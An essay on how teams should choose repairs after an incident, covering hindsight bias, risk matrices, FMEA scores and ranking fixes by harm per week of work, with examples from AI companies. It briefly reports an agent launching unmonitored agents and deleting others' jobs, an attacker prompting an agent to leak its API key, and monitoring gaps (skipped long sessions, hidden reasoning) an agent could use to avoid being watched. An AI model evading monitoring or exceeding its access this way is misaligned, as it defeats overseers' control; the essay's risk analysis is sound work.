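Some of this reassurance can be justified. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of surveillance data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but at Atlanta aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times. That could mean Atlanta is dangerous, or that its controllers are good at handling aircraft close together. The right reading depends on what prevented the harm. Google had planned the spare capacity that absorbed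 its disk-erasing accident, so it could count on that capacity again, but a team whose escaped agent happened to copy only worthless files can't count on the same outcome next time.

The way people describe a near miss also seems to affect how they judge later risks. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin showing that people underestimate later danger when they interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur. People are more likely to interpret a leak that way when told "the sandbox leaked but we lost nothing" than when told "the sandbox leaked and the next files could have been passwords". Leaders may also have some influence, since a study of NASA described in *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA’s Tragedies* (2014) found that people recognised more near misses when the organisation emphasised a project's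 significance.

### Which problems get attention

Airlines show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, analysed US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger.

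In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines flight made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station, according to Georgetown University. Pilots had used the same kind of approach before and had stopped in time. Each of those landings was a chance to notice the problem, but there was no accident to investigate.

Postmortems make this worse if only a large failure can trigger one. Suppose the chatbot's language filter lets through 200 harmful replies a year, each doing $1,000 of damage. The total is $200,000, the same as for the sandbox path, but no single reply would be serious enough to trigger a postmortem. The sandbox leak gets a written review, several owners and a deadline, while people work on the filter only in whatever time they have left.

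The opposite can also happen, when small, frequent failures take attention away from a large, rare one. The engineer Brooker imagines a community of 100 houses, each with its own cornfield, wood pile and septic tank, that all share one well. The maintenance staff meet every week and carefully deal with whatever broke. The well accounts for 1 in 301 problems, so it gets about a third of a percent of their effort, until it fails and every house loses its water.

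Brooker blames the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily, which explains both cases. A dramatic accident is easy to remember, and so is an empty wood pile that comes up every Monday. On the team's register, the slow withdrawal of faulty releases looks most like the well. It may never cause an incident itself, but it would make almost any incident with a released product last longer. A team that weights its attention by both frequency and harm would be less likely to overlook either kind of problem, though it would still have to remember to list them.

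### Do warnings and postmortem guides help?

Telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't seem to help much. When Fischhoff did this, the average effect fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2, which could have been chance. The bias also remains when people agree that the outcome is irrelevant. In their fourth study, Baron and Hershey counted students' ratings of decisions only if the students said that outcomes should not affect those ratings, and still found the bias. After the first study, four students said they had not taken the outcome into account, but all four had.

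Postmortem guides therefore try to change how people carry out the review. *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from the incident-response software company PagerDuty, recommends starting the timeline before the incident and working forward, rather than working back from the resolution. It also suggests inviting someone from another team to ask questions. Microsoft's *Common traps to avoid* warns against words such as "carelessly" and "should have", because a reviewer who uses them is judging people by an outcome they couldn't have known.

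Whether a forward timeline reduces hindsight bias depends partly on what causes the bias. Fischhoff considered whether people reason backward from the outcome and so overlook the other ways events could have gone. If so, working forward should help. But he thought his results fitted another explanation better, that people absorb the outcome into everything else they know as soon as they hear it. In that case, reviewers who know the outcome are biased before they start the timeline, and it would be safer to get ratings from someone who doesn't know which issue caused the failure.

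The guides are also mainly meant to stop reviewers from blaming individuals and to help them understand one failure, which is a narrower purpose than deciding what to repair. Microsoft discourages statements like "The monitoring system failed to detect the problem" because they describe something that didn't happen. That is good advice for reconstructing Friday night, but on Monday the team has to think about things that haven't happened, including failures from the other six issues. A blameless account of the leak won't show how dangerous those issues are.

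A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper in 2003 comes closer to addressing the choice between policies. It contrasts two ways to make medicine safer. The first is to reconstruct past errors and remove their causes, and the second is to use past experience to anticipate where the next problems could arise. The commentary argues that the first is especially vulnerable to hindsight, because it depends on reconstructing the past accurately, and favors the second. It acknowledges that hindsight can also mislead people using the second, by making the important information seem more noticeable than it was.

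### METR's two security incidents

METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. In its August account, METR (2026) treats both as near misses, although their visible damage was very different.

In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently turned the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent to reveal its API key, which gave METR access to an AI company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits. METR lost no cash because the company had granted the credits for free. Nobody noticed the theft, partly because the free credits came with no bill to look at and no spending limit on the key. METR's staff were also used to heavy usage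 and spurious error messages from their own large tests.

In May, attackers who seemed to be after money, and possibly access to the most advanced AI models, began probing METR's public systems. At the time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to send database queries through its public transcript viewer. A bug made it possible to reach unpublished test results, and the database contained some data from sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same endpoint, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

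The March incident turned out far worse, but the May incident could arguably have done more damage. The key stolen in the March incident gave access only to public models, while the database exposed in the May incident held data that METR was supposed to protect much more closely. METR had taken the endpoint offline in its first response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It avoided harm from the bug partly because the attackers didn't try that endpoint again.

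METR made its main architectural change in response to the May incident, in which it apparently lost no data. It took the faulty query service offline and now runs its public applications in a separate environment from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public application can't expose internal data. After the March incident, it tightened its rules on where staff may put credentials, introduced security reviews for apps that researchers make public, and added spending alerts where it could. It also hired a security lead, shut down old infrastructure and began regular reviews of possible threats across its systems.

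These changes go well beyond cause-only repair. The separate environment protects against faults that METR hasn't found yet, and some of the general measures address weaknesses that played no part in either incident. METR doesn't describe ranking its known issues by their earlier severity, so this isn't an example of the equal-severity rule. METR also had unusually clear signs of danger, because it had been warned that attackers were targeting it and could see them trying to get in. Airlines also learned from near misses when the signs of danger were clear. A team that finds an exposed database but sees no attackers has just as much reason to fix it, but will probably feel less urgency.

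## Establishing how serious each problem looked beforehand

To apply the equal-severity rule after its May incident, METR would have needed to know how serious its other weaknesses had looked in April. The team with the leaky sandbox needs the same information about its register. The rule comes with no official procedure, but a reasonable one would be:

1. Freeze the records as they stood before the incident.
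2. List every issue that someone had recorded by then.
3. Rate each issue using only the information available at the time.
4. Give the job of rating to people who don't know which issue failed.
5. Set the threshold at the failed issue's rating, and repair everything at or above it.

A team that already has dated ratings it trusts can skip the third and fourth steps. Few teams will be that lucky.

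### Freezing the records

On Monday morning, before anyone discusses causes, someone should make a read-only copy of the register, the test results and the relevant messages as they stood on Friday afternoon. People edit registers after an incident, usually for good reasons. An engineer who changes the sandbox entry from "medium" to "critical" on Saturday keeps the register useful but overwrites the best evidence of how serious the issue looked on Friday.

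In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had found a gap in its safeguards between the February and August reports, both of which are public. The equal-severity rule would use the original "very low" rating, even though Anthropic no longer believes it.

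A record of how serious each problem looked also needs to include the rating scale used at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, went through five versions between February and July. One of them changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A rating of "below the threshold" therefore meant something different in February than in July. Anthropic (2026) keeps dated copies of the old versions online, so readers can still find out which meaning applied.

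### Where to look for known issues

The team can start with the register, but some issues never reach it. These may appear only in staff warnings, published risk reports, evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), or the findings of *red teams* (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). For each issue, the team should note when it was first recorded and the original wording.

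Some of these sources already compare issues with each other. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports that a METR staff member tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, "but none as severe as the ones we were already aware of". Anthropic therefore already knew of some weaknesses and had some way of judging which were worse, which is most of what the rule requires. Outsiders can't see how Anthropic made the comparison, though.

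AI companies publish much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found that none publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified. NVIDIA came close to describing a register, with a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" that it maps to its assets. But no company scored above 10% on using red-team findings to update its view of the risks. The scores cover only the frameworks, so some companies may keep better lists in private.

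Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the evidence on each threat, the safeguards in place, and any notable ways its practice departed from the previous report. It must also document staff reports of possible policy breaches, whether or not they prove true, and update its board on them every quarter. These are useful dated records, but the policy doesn't require a list of known issues with a rating for each. The first Risk Report, in February, covered what Anthropic called "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", which would leave out the agreeable chatbot and probably most of the example register.

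The August report has a section on failures in Anthropic's safety processes. In one, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and it launched unmonitored agents with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed only after the agent had deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The section is unusually frank, but it lists things that had already gone wrong. Applying the equal-severity rule also requires knowing about weaknesses that hadn't caused trouble yet, so nobody outside the company could apply it from these reports.

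### Multiplying ranks

Estimating how serious a problem looked beforehand requires a probability and an amount of harm. Financial institutions combine the same two quantities to assess errors in their statistical models, according to O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), and call the result "materiality". Many organisations use scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 instead, because people find it easier to pick a score than to state a probability, but doing arithmetic with these scores causes problems.

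Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method that engineers developed and hospitals later adopted. A team maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect before it does harm. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

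The scores are only ranks, so an 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose each step up the severity scale doubles the harm, and each step up the occurrence scale doubles the probability. The team gives the sandbox path 9 for severity and 2 for occurrence, and gives the chatbot 5 for both. The correct way to combine these ranks is to add them, which gives 11 for the path and 10 for the chatbot, so the path is twice as serious. But FMEA multiplies them. With a detection score of 5 for each, the path gets 90 and the chatbot gets 125. If the chatbot then failed, the team would not fix the path under the equal-severity rule, even though the path was more serious.

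The detection score can also distort the result by double counting. If the team's estimate of how often an issue will cause harm already allows for the chance of catching it in time, a separate detection score counts that chance again.

According to a guide from the vendor Sensemore, the handbook shared by the American and German car industry groups, AIAG and VDA, replaces multiplying the three scores with a table for looking them up together, so a low score elsewhere can no longer cancel out a high severity. People can still disagree about the scores, however. When two similar teams from one healthcare organisation analysed the same process separately, they drew similar maps of its steps but listed different failures and arrived at very different numbers.

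### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of harm along the other. Each cell has a label such as "low" or "high". Cox's mathematical analysis of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same label, and a smaller risk can get a higher label than a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, based on a US military standard, in which this happens to two environmental hazards.

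The worst results come when the likelier problems do less harm. Take a simple matrix that splits probability at 50% and harm at $5 million. An issue below both lines is "low", and an issue above one of them is "medium":

| Chance in a year | Harm | Label | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $1 million | Medium | $650,000 |
| 40% | $3.5 million | Low | $1,400,000 |
| 30% | $4.5 million | Low | $1,350,000 |
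| 10% | $6.5 million | Medium | $650,000 |

Each "low" issue is more than twice as serious as either "medium" one. Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would produce better decisions. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is common because many situations mix frequent small problems with rare large ones. A company that runs both a chatbot and autonomous agents would be an example.

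The risk practitioner Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices can mislead, especially when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. He still finds them useful for keeping a workshop on track and getting people to talk, which he thinks sometimes matters more than the rating. That is a fair reason to use a matrix in a meeting, but it doesn't help much here, because the equal-severity rule depends on the rating itself.

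Coarse scales have another drawback when one rating becomes a cutoff. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. If the failed issue had a 3, "at least as serious" would include three quarters of a typical register, plus the 5s. One person's choice between a 3 and a 4 could decide whether dozens of repairs go ahead. Written definitions for each score may not solve this, because people interpret the same descriptions very differently even when they have guidelines.

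### Scores for software flaws, and direct estimates

Security teams have two better-developed scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how much damage an attacker could do and how technically easy the flaw is to exploit, but not how likely anyone is to try. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days.

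CVSS is therefore more informative about *h*, and EPSS about *p*. Multiplying them still wouldn't give ex ante severity, since a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 doesn't do exactly twice the harm of one with a 5. But EPSS would be very useful on Monday because its statistical model produces new scores every day and the old ones stay available, so nobody has to remember how likely an attack seemed last week. Neither system was built for most of the problems in the example register. An agreeable chatbot isn't a software flaw in this sense, and a badly configured private sandbox won't appear in a public list.

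For those issues, the team has to estimate the probability and the harm directly, preferably as ranges. Anthropic's August report does this for one threat, novel biological weapons, and thezvi summarises the figures. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the weapon is then used or gets out at 5% to 20% per decade. Its overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, so the top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low. Ranges this wide reflect the uncertainty better than a single number would. They can still show that one issue was far worse than another, but not that two were equally serious.

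### Raters who don't know what failed

To keep hindsight out of the ratings, the team could describe each of the seven issues on one page, in the same format, using only the frozen records. It could then send the pages to contractors who haven't heard about the leak. The descriptions need to be about equally detailed, or the longest will reveal which issue failed. Afterwards, the team should ask the raters to guess which issue it was. Random guesses would be right one time in seven, so if most of the raters guess correctly, they weren't blind.

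Rating how serious a problem looked beforehand gets much harder once an incident is in the news. Few security engineers could have rated OpenAI's sandboxes in August 2026 without knowing about the Hugging Face incident. A language model might be able to, if its training data ends before the incident and the prompt doesn't mention it. For a related task, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the August report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that after 24 minutes the model flagged one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports".

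That review wasn't blind, and the model's own output noted a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was checking claims about Claude models. Still, it shows that a model can read far more of the old record than a busy contractor would. Before relying on a model for ratings, a team should check how accurate its estimates are on old issues, including some that later led to failures.

### Setting the threshold

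Suppose the raters put both the sandbox path and the chatbot at $200,000 a year. The sandbox path is the one that failed, so its score sets the threshold. The chatbot only just qualifies, and with a slightly different panel it might not have. If two issues are equally serious and the raters' errors are independent, the one that didn't fail has only about an even chance of scoring as high as the one that did.

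The team can allow for this with a margin, for example by including everything rated at least half the threshold. It should choose the margin before seeing the ratings, because otherwise someone will probably argue for one that leaves out the most expensive repair.

A different problem arises when nobody had recorded the issue before the failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nothing alerted the company. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. In its February report, Anthropic had not considered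 the platforms as a source of risk.

If nobody had noticed an issue beforehand, it is more sensible to ask how a competent person would have rated it in February, had someone described it to them, than to treat its ex ante severity as zero. A severity of zero would put every issue Anthropic knew about within the threshold. A blind panel can provide the rating, but the rating may matter less than the issue's absence from the list. Anthropic concluded that there was an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". The equal-severity rule can't help with those, so the company also needs to search for similar gaps.

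The threshold also falls very low if the team knew about the issue but had rated it trivial. If the team had put the chance of a leak through the sandbox path at 1 in 1,000 a year, the issue's severity would be only $2,800, and nearly everything on the register would qualify for repair. Before accepting this, the team should consider how often such ratings are badly wrong. Suppose one in 20 of its "1 in 1,000" issues really has a 1 in 10 chance of failing each year. Out of 20,000 such issues, the 19,000 rated correctly would cause 19 incidents a year, and the 1,000 rated wrongly would cause 100. So when one of these issues fails, there is an 84% chance that its rating was badly wrong.

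That is a good reason to get a new blind rating before using the old one as a cutoff. If the new raters put the path at $200,000, the team can use that figure. If they also call it trivial, the failure may just have been bad luck, but the rule would still require the team to repair almost everything. Few teams could afford that, so most would have to rank the repairs by cost instead.

Sometimes the ratings exist but are too vague to compare. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. As thezvi notes, neither label seems to have a strict definition, so a reader can't tell whether the risk went up by half or by a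 factor of ten. Outside reviewers may also not accept the label. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating for risks from AI that automates research. METR (2026) also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

When labels are this vague, a team can instead ask the raters which issue in each pair looked more serious, with the option to say they can't tell. Seven issues make 21 pairs, which would take perhaps an afternoon. The raters have to compare all 21, because asking only about pairs that include the sandbox path would reveal which issue caused the failure. An issue counts as having looked as serious beforehand if most raters place it above the sandbox path or level with it.

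### Reasons to underrate an issue, or not to record it

Under the equal-severity rule, a high rating can create work, so an issue's owner has an incentive to rate it too low. An issue rated at $200,000 comes up for repair whenever anything with the same or a lower rating fails. It comes up less often if its owner rates it at $20,000, and never if its owner leaves it off the register. A manager who wants money for a favourite project has an incentive to exaggerate instead.

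Staff can be more candid in their ratings under the cause-only rule, because an issue's rating has no effect on what the team must repair after something else fails.

Other teams provide a partial check on underrating. If an underrated issue fails, it sets a low threshold and creates extra work for them, so they have a reason to challenge ratings that look too low. This check is probably weak when failures are rare. It would help to have someone other than the people who would do the repairs set the ratings, and to have a blind panel re-rate a few randomly chosen entries every quarter, so that a habit of underrating shows up before an incident.

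Staff also need a safe way to add an issue that their manager would prefer to leave out. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, lets them choose who receives the report and promises to protect them from retaliation. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies committed to little or nothing of this kind. But even Anthropic's channel is for breaches of its policy, and rating a chatbot problem too leniently wouldn't normally be one.

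Lawyers may have a stronger objection, because a dated list of unrepaired dangers can become evidence that the company knew about them. After Anthropic disclosed its cybersecurity incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't fully answered whether anyone inside or outside had warned it of the risk. A company that kept a thorough list might well have to admit that someone had. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. That protection doesn't cover a list written before the accident.

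But a register can also help the company in court. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a well-known American negligence case, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. A court could use the example team's register to make the same comparison. The team declined to spend $230,000 to prevent an expected $200,000 of harm in the coming year, which looks reasonable. If the repair had cost $20,000, the register would rightly count against the team. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that the legal exposure created by detailed public commitments is part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

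Even without a register, the warnings will still be in chat messages and test logs, but there will be no record of why the team decided to wait. O'Reilly recommends involving lawyers early, partly because legal privilege can keep confidential legal advice out of court. Privilege generally protects the advice, not the underlying facts, so sending the register to a lawyer won't hide the path through the package service. The better precaution is to record the reason for each delay and a date for reviewing the issue.

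An AI company also has to consider who else might read the list. The entry about monitoring software that skips very long sessions would tell an attacker, or an AI agent, how to avoid being watched. Anthropic asked several of its models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, and according to thezvi they didn't mention some simple ways to disable it. They might do better if they could read the list. An AI company therefore has to keep the list away from its agents and out of its training data, which can be difficult. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that a misconfigured filter had failed to remove transcripts it meant to exclude from the training data of several generations of models.

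## Deciding how many problems to fix, and in what order

The team can't decide how much to repair from even careful ratings alone, because the ratings leave out how much work each repair takes. In the earlier example, the sandbox and chatbot repairs took the same amount of work. In practice, moving passwords out of a log might take a few days, while changing how a chatbot treats its users can take months.

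Suppose the team goes back through the register and estimates the work as well as the harm. These figures are invented, and they assume that each repair removes all the harm expected from its issue:

| Issue | Expected harm a year | Repair time | Yearly harm removed per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords in test logs | $200,000 | 1 week | $200,000 |
| Monitoring that skips long sessions | $150,000 | 1 week | $150,000 |
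| Reasoning visible to a grader | $60,000 | Half a week | $120,000 |
| Sandbox path (the one that failed) | $200,000 | 2 weeks | $100,000 |
| Weak language filter | $200,000 | 2 weeks | $100,000 |
| Slow withdrawal of releases | $400,000 | 8 weeks | $50,000 |
| Agreeable chatbot | $200,000 | 10 weeks | $20,000 |

The team has ten weeks before it must return to other work. Under the cause-only rule, it spends two of them on the sandbox path and removes $200,000 of expected harm a year.

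Under the equal-severity rule, the threshold is $200,000, so the team must also repair the passwords, the language filter, the slow withdrawal and the chatbot. The five repairs remove $1.2 million of harm a year but take 23 weeks, and the rule doesn't set their order. If the team started with the chatbot, it would take all ten weeks, remove no more harm than the cause-only rule does in two weeks, and leave the sandbox path open.

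A third policy is to work down the last column of the table. In 6.5 weeks, the team completes the top five repairs and removes $810,000 of harm a year. The remaining 3.5 weeks aren't enough to fix the slow withdrawal, but no other combination that fits into ten weeks removes more harm.

The equal-severity rule also leaves out the monitoring gap and the visible reasoning, which fall below the threshold but are among the quickest problems to fix. If the team fixed those two instead of the chatbot, it would remove $1.21 million in 14.5 weeks, slightly more than it would remove in 23 weeks by following the rule.

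The team should therefore consider every issue that looked as bad before the failure as the one that caused it, and order the fixes by the resources each fix requires. It should record a decision on each issue, even if the decision is to wait.

The order matters even for a team that intends to make every repair, because each problem keeps doing harm until it is fixed. If the team makes the equal-severity rule's five repairs in the order of the table, it can expect the five problems to do about $223,000 of harm before they are all fixed, compared with about $427,000 in the reverse order.

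The incident barely changes this ranking. If the ratings share an error, the order stays the same. If their errors are separate and the sandbox path rises to $290,000, that path moves from fourth to third, but the team still makes the same five repairs.

The US government moved towards a graded order of this kind in June 2026, when a directive from CISA (2026) told federal agencies to repair high-risk security flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. Previously, every flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting had the same deadline, according to the security company Tenable. Deadlines now run from three days to the next system upgrade, depending on four criteria. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that vets cloud services, lists these as public exposure, known exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, and technical impact. Cost isn't one of them, although waiting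 for an upgrade probably makes many repairs cheaper.

### Problems that have to wait

The slow withdrawal and the chatbot are still on the register after ten weeks, and both looked at least as serious as the issue that caused the failure. Until it fixes them, the team can restrict the product, pause it, or have someone formally accept the risk.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can restrict an AI model already in use, by limiting who uses it, how often, with which features and for what purposes. For the chatbot, the team could reset each conversation after a set number of messages, which might stop it from reinforcing a false belief for hours. Restrictions are harder to apply directly to the slow withdrawal, but the team could cap the number of people who get a new release at first, so that a faulty one reaches fewer of them during the day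 it takes to withdraw. These measures work only while the developer controls access, so it can't impose them on a model that people have already downloaded.

A restriction can remove more harm per week of work than a permanent repair. If the message limit takes half a week to build and halves the harm from the chatbot, it removes $200,000 of yearly harm per week of work, as much as the best repair in the table. But it weakens the case for the permanent repair, which would then take ten weeks to remove only the remaining $100,000 a year. A team that keeps ranking work this way may never get to that repair, and users could be stuck with the limit for years.

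A pause prevents more harm but causes more disruption. The chatbot's expected harm is about $3,800 a week, so switching it off for the ten weeks of repair would avoid about $38,000. A shutdown is hard to justify for that amount when many people use the product, unless the team fears something much worse than the average. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. Pausing training, as OpenAI did in 2026, at least leaves existing customers with a working product.

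If the team neither repairs nor restricts an issue, someone should sign a document accepting the risk. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, an article on Google's practice, argue that a team with unfinished repairs is implicitly agreeing to suffer the same outage again. A signature makes that agreement explicit. The document should state the expected harm, the reason for waiting, any restriction in place and the date the acceptance expires. The signer should have the power to fund the repair or stop the product, because an engineer who can do neither has no real choice about accepting the risk.

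The expiry date matters because managers leave. At a Swedish university hospital, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, asked managers about past incident investigations. A new chief medical officer had looked at the recommendations from only 3 of 29 investigations that began under a predecessor, and new heads of department had done so in 6 of 41 cases. A new manager should therefore have to renew or refuse an acceptance. Expiry also needs a consequence, because otherwise the renewal just becomes another overdue task for the team. For example, the chatbot could switch to a restricted mode until someone signs again.

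### The costs of a longer list

Repairs can introduce new faults. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of several processes, the figure was 39%. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe how a repair can break something that used to work, and how the repair for that can break something else.

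If one repair in five goes wrong, a team that makes five repairs has about a two in three chance of at least one bad one, compared with one in five under the cause-only rule. Ranking problems by value doesn't reduce this risk, because it also led to five repairs. The team can reduce it by dropping repairs with small benefits. For example, fixing the visible reasoning saves $60,000 a year, so if a botched fix would do $300,000 of harm, the expected net benefit is zero.

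A wide fix may also require engineers to change code they don't know. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files involved. We would need these developers' share of correct fixes to know whether they make more mistakes, but they probably do. The risk is harder to contain in AI models. Retraining a chatbot to disagree more could change its behaviour in conversations that had nothing wrong with them, so the team would have to test far more than the original fault.

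The other common objection is that teams don't finish long lists. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes its incident reports and much of the work that follows. Pope and Sillito (2026), in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, traced 810 tasks from these reports. By spring 2025, engineers had completed 72.6% of them and abandoned 10.9%, and the rest were still open.

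Engineers finished 88% of high-priority tasks, 67% of medium-priority ones and 43% of low-priority ones. Part of that gap may come from people lowering the priority of work they no longer intended to do. Still, a team that marks every repair as urgent loses a useful way to help the most important ones get finished.

The 72.6% may also be too high, because about 30% of the action items in the incident reports didn't link to a task or any other record of work. The tasks that engineers did close took a median of 68 days, and a quarter took more than 447. The median for a sample of Wikimedia's other tasks was 29 days. Pope and Sillito looked into the delays and found tasks that competed with other work, needed expertise that wasn't available, or had been forgotten in the backlog.

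Data from a vendor, incident.io, look much better. *Where does the time go after you resolve an incident?* reports a median of seven days across 14,000 follow-up tasks, but it doesn't give the share that customers never finish.

Hospitals seem to do worse than Wikimedia. Of 254 recommendations in the Swedish study, managers had acted on 45% and not on 33%, and nobody could say what had happened to the other 22%. Managers acted on recommendations for changes within a single department only slightly more often than on those that needed help from elsewhere in the hospital (47% and 42%). Wrigstad and colleagues stress that most of the completed actions were changes within a single department, but most of the recommendations were for such changes too.

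A long list can also consist mostly of weak measures. *As recomendações baseadas em análises de causa raiz são efetivas e sustentáveis?* summarises an analysis of 227 hospital reviews in Victoria, Australia, which found about five recommendations per review. An expert rated only 8% of the recommendations strong, meaning likely to be effective and to last. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* draws on a survey in which the vast majority of health staff disagreed that organisations reliably carry out recommendations or that patients become safer as a result.

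Even a list limited to serious problems can be too long for the people working on it to finish. CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to CyberScoop, Verizon found that more than 13,000 organisations fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had more of these flaws to fix.

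Finishing repairs can limit the damage from failures years later. After its automation erased disks worldwide, Google spent several weeks checking that automation and adding safeguards. Because of that work, a similar incident three years later did much less damage. Lunney and colleagues say the most common failing in Google's thousands of postmortems was a lack of follow-up. They found that among open tasks, high-priority ones were almost as old as trivial ones. They advise closing tasks the team will never have time for. In the example, that would mean taking the chatbot repair off the active list once someone has signed to accept the risk.

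Finally, each week spent on repairs delays other work, which can include other safety work. Suppose the same engineers are needed for a new version of the coding assistant that would prevent $1 million of harm a year. Each week of delay then allows about $19,000 of harm. The equal-severity rule takes 16.5 weeks longer than the ranked list and prevents $390,000 more harm a year, but the delay allows about $317,000 of harm, which offsets most of the first year's gain.

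Withdrawing a model as a precaution also has a commercial cost. O'Brien and colleagues worry that the company will lose ground to less cautious competitors, in which case the withdrawal might not make the public much safer. They suggest industry standards and regulation to reduce that pressure. But a developer has an obvious motive to exaggerate the cost of delay, so its estimate deserves the same scrutiny as the estimates of harm.

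### When average harm is misleading

Two problems can have the same expected harm but need different treatment. Suppose one costs $200,000 every year, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $2 billion of harm. A company worth $500 million could easily absorb the first, but the second, if it happened, would ruin the company and leave other people to bear most of the loss.

The estimate for the second issue is also much less reliable. If the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1.1 million a year, more than five times the original figure. The nuclear industry's record of billion-dollar accidents suggests that errors of this size happen.

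The visible reasoning could be an issue of this kind. The team estimated its cost at $60,000 a year because in most years it would do no damage. But if training teaches models to leave their intentions out of their reasoning, the company may lose its best chance of noticing a rare and very serious failure.

For such issues, a company can set a limit before it ranks anything, such as a maximum yearly chance of causing more harm than it could pay for. The team then repairs or restricts everything over the limit, even at a high cost, and ranks the rest. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend an "extremely high bar" for putting models back into service after they have been shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe. The limit needs to include a probability because almost any weakness in a powerful AI system could lead to disaster in some imaginable case. A team that had to treat every such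 weakness as catastrophic would again have an endless list of problems to fix.

Ranking also goes wrong when issues are dangerous mainly in combination. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarises two theories of how such combinations cause failures. According to Perrow, small failures can interact in unexpected ways in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. In Hollnagel's model, ordinary variation in several parts can add up to a failure even if no single part breaks.

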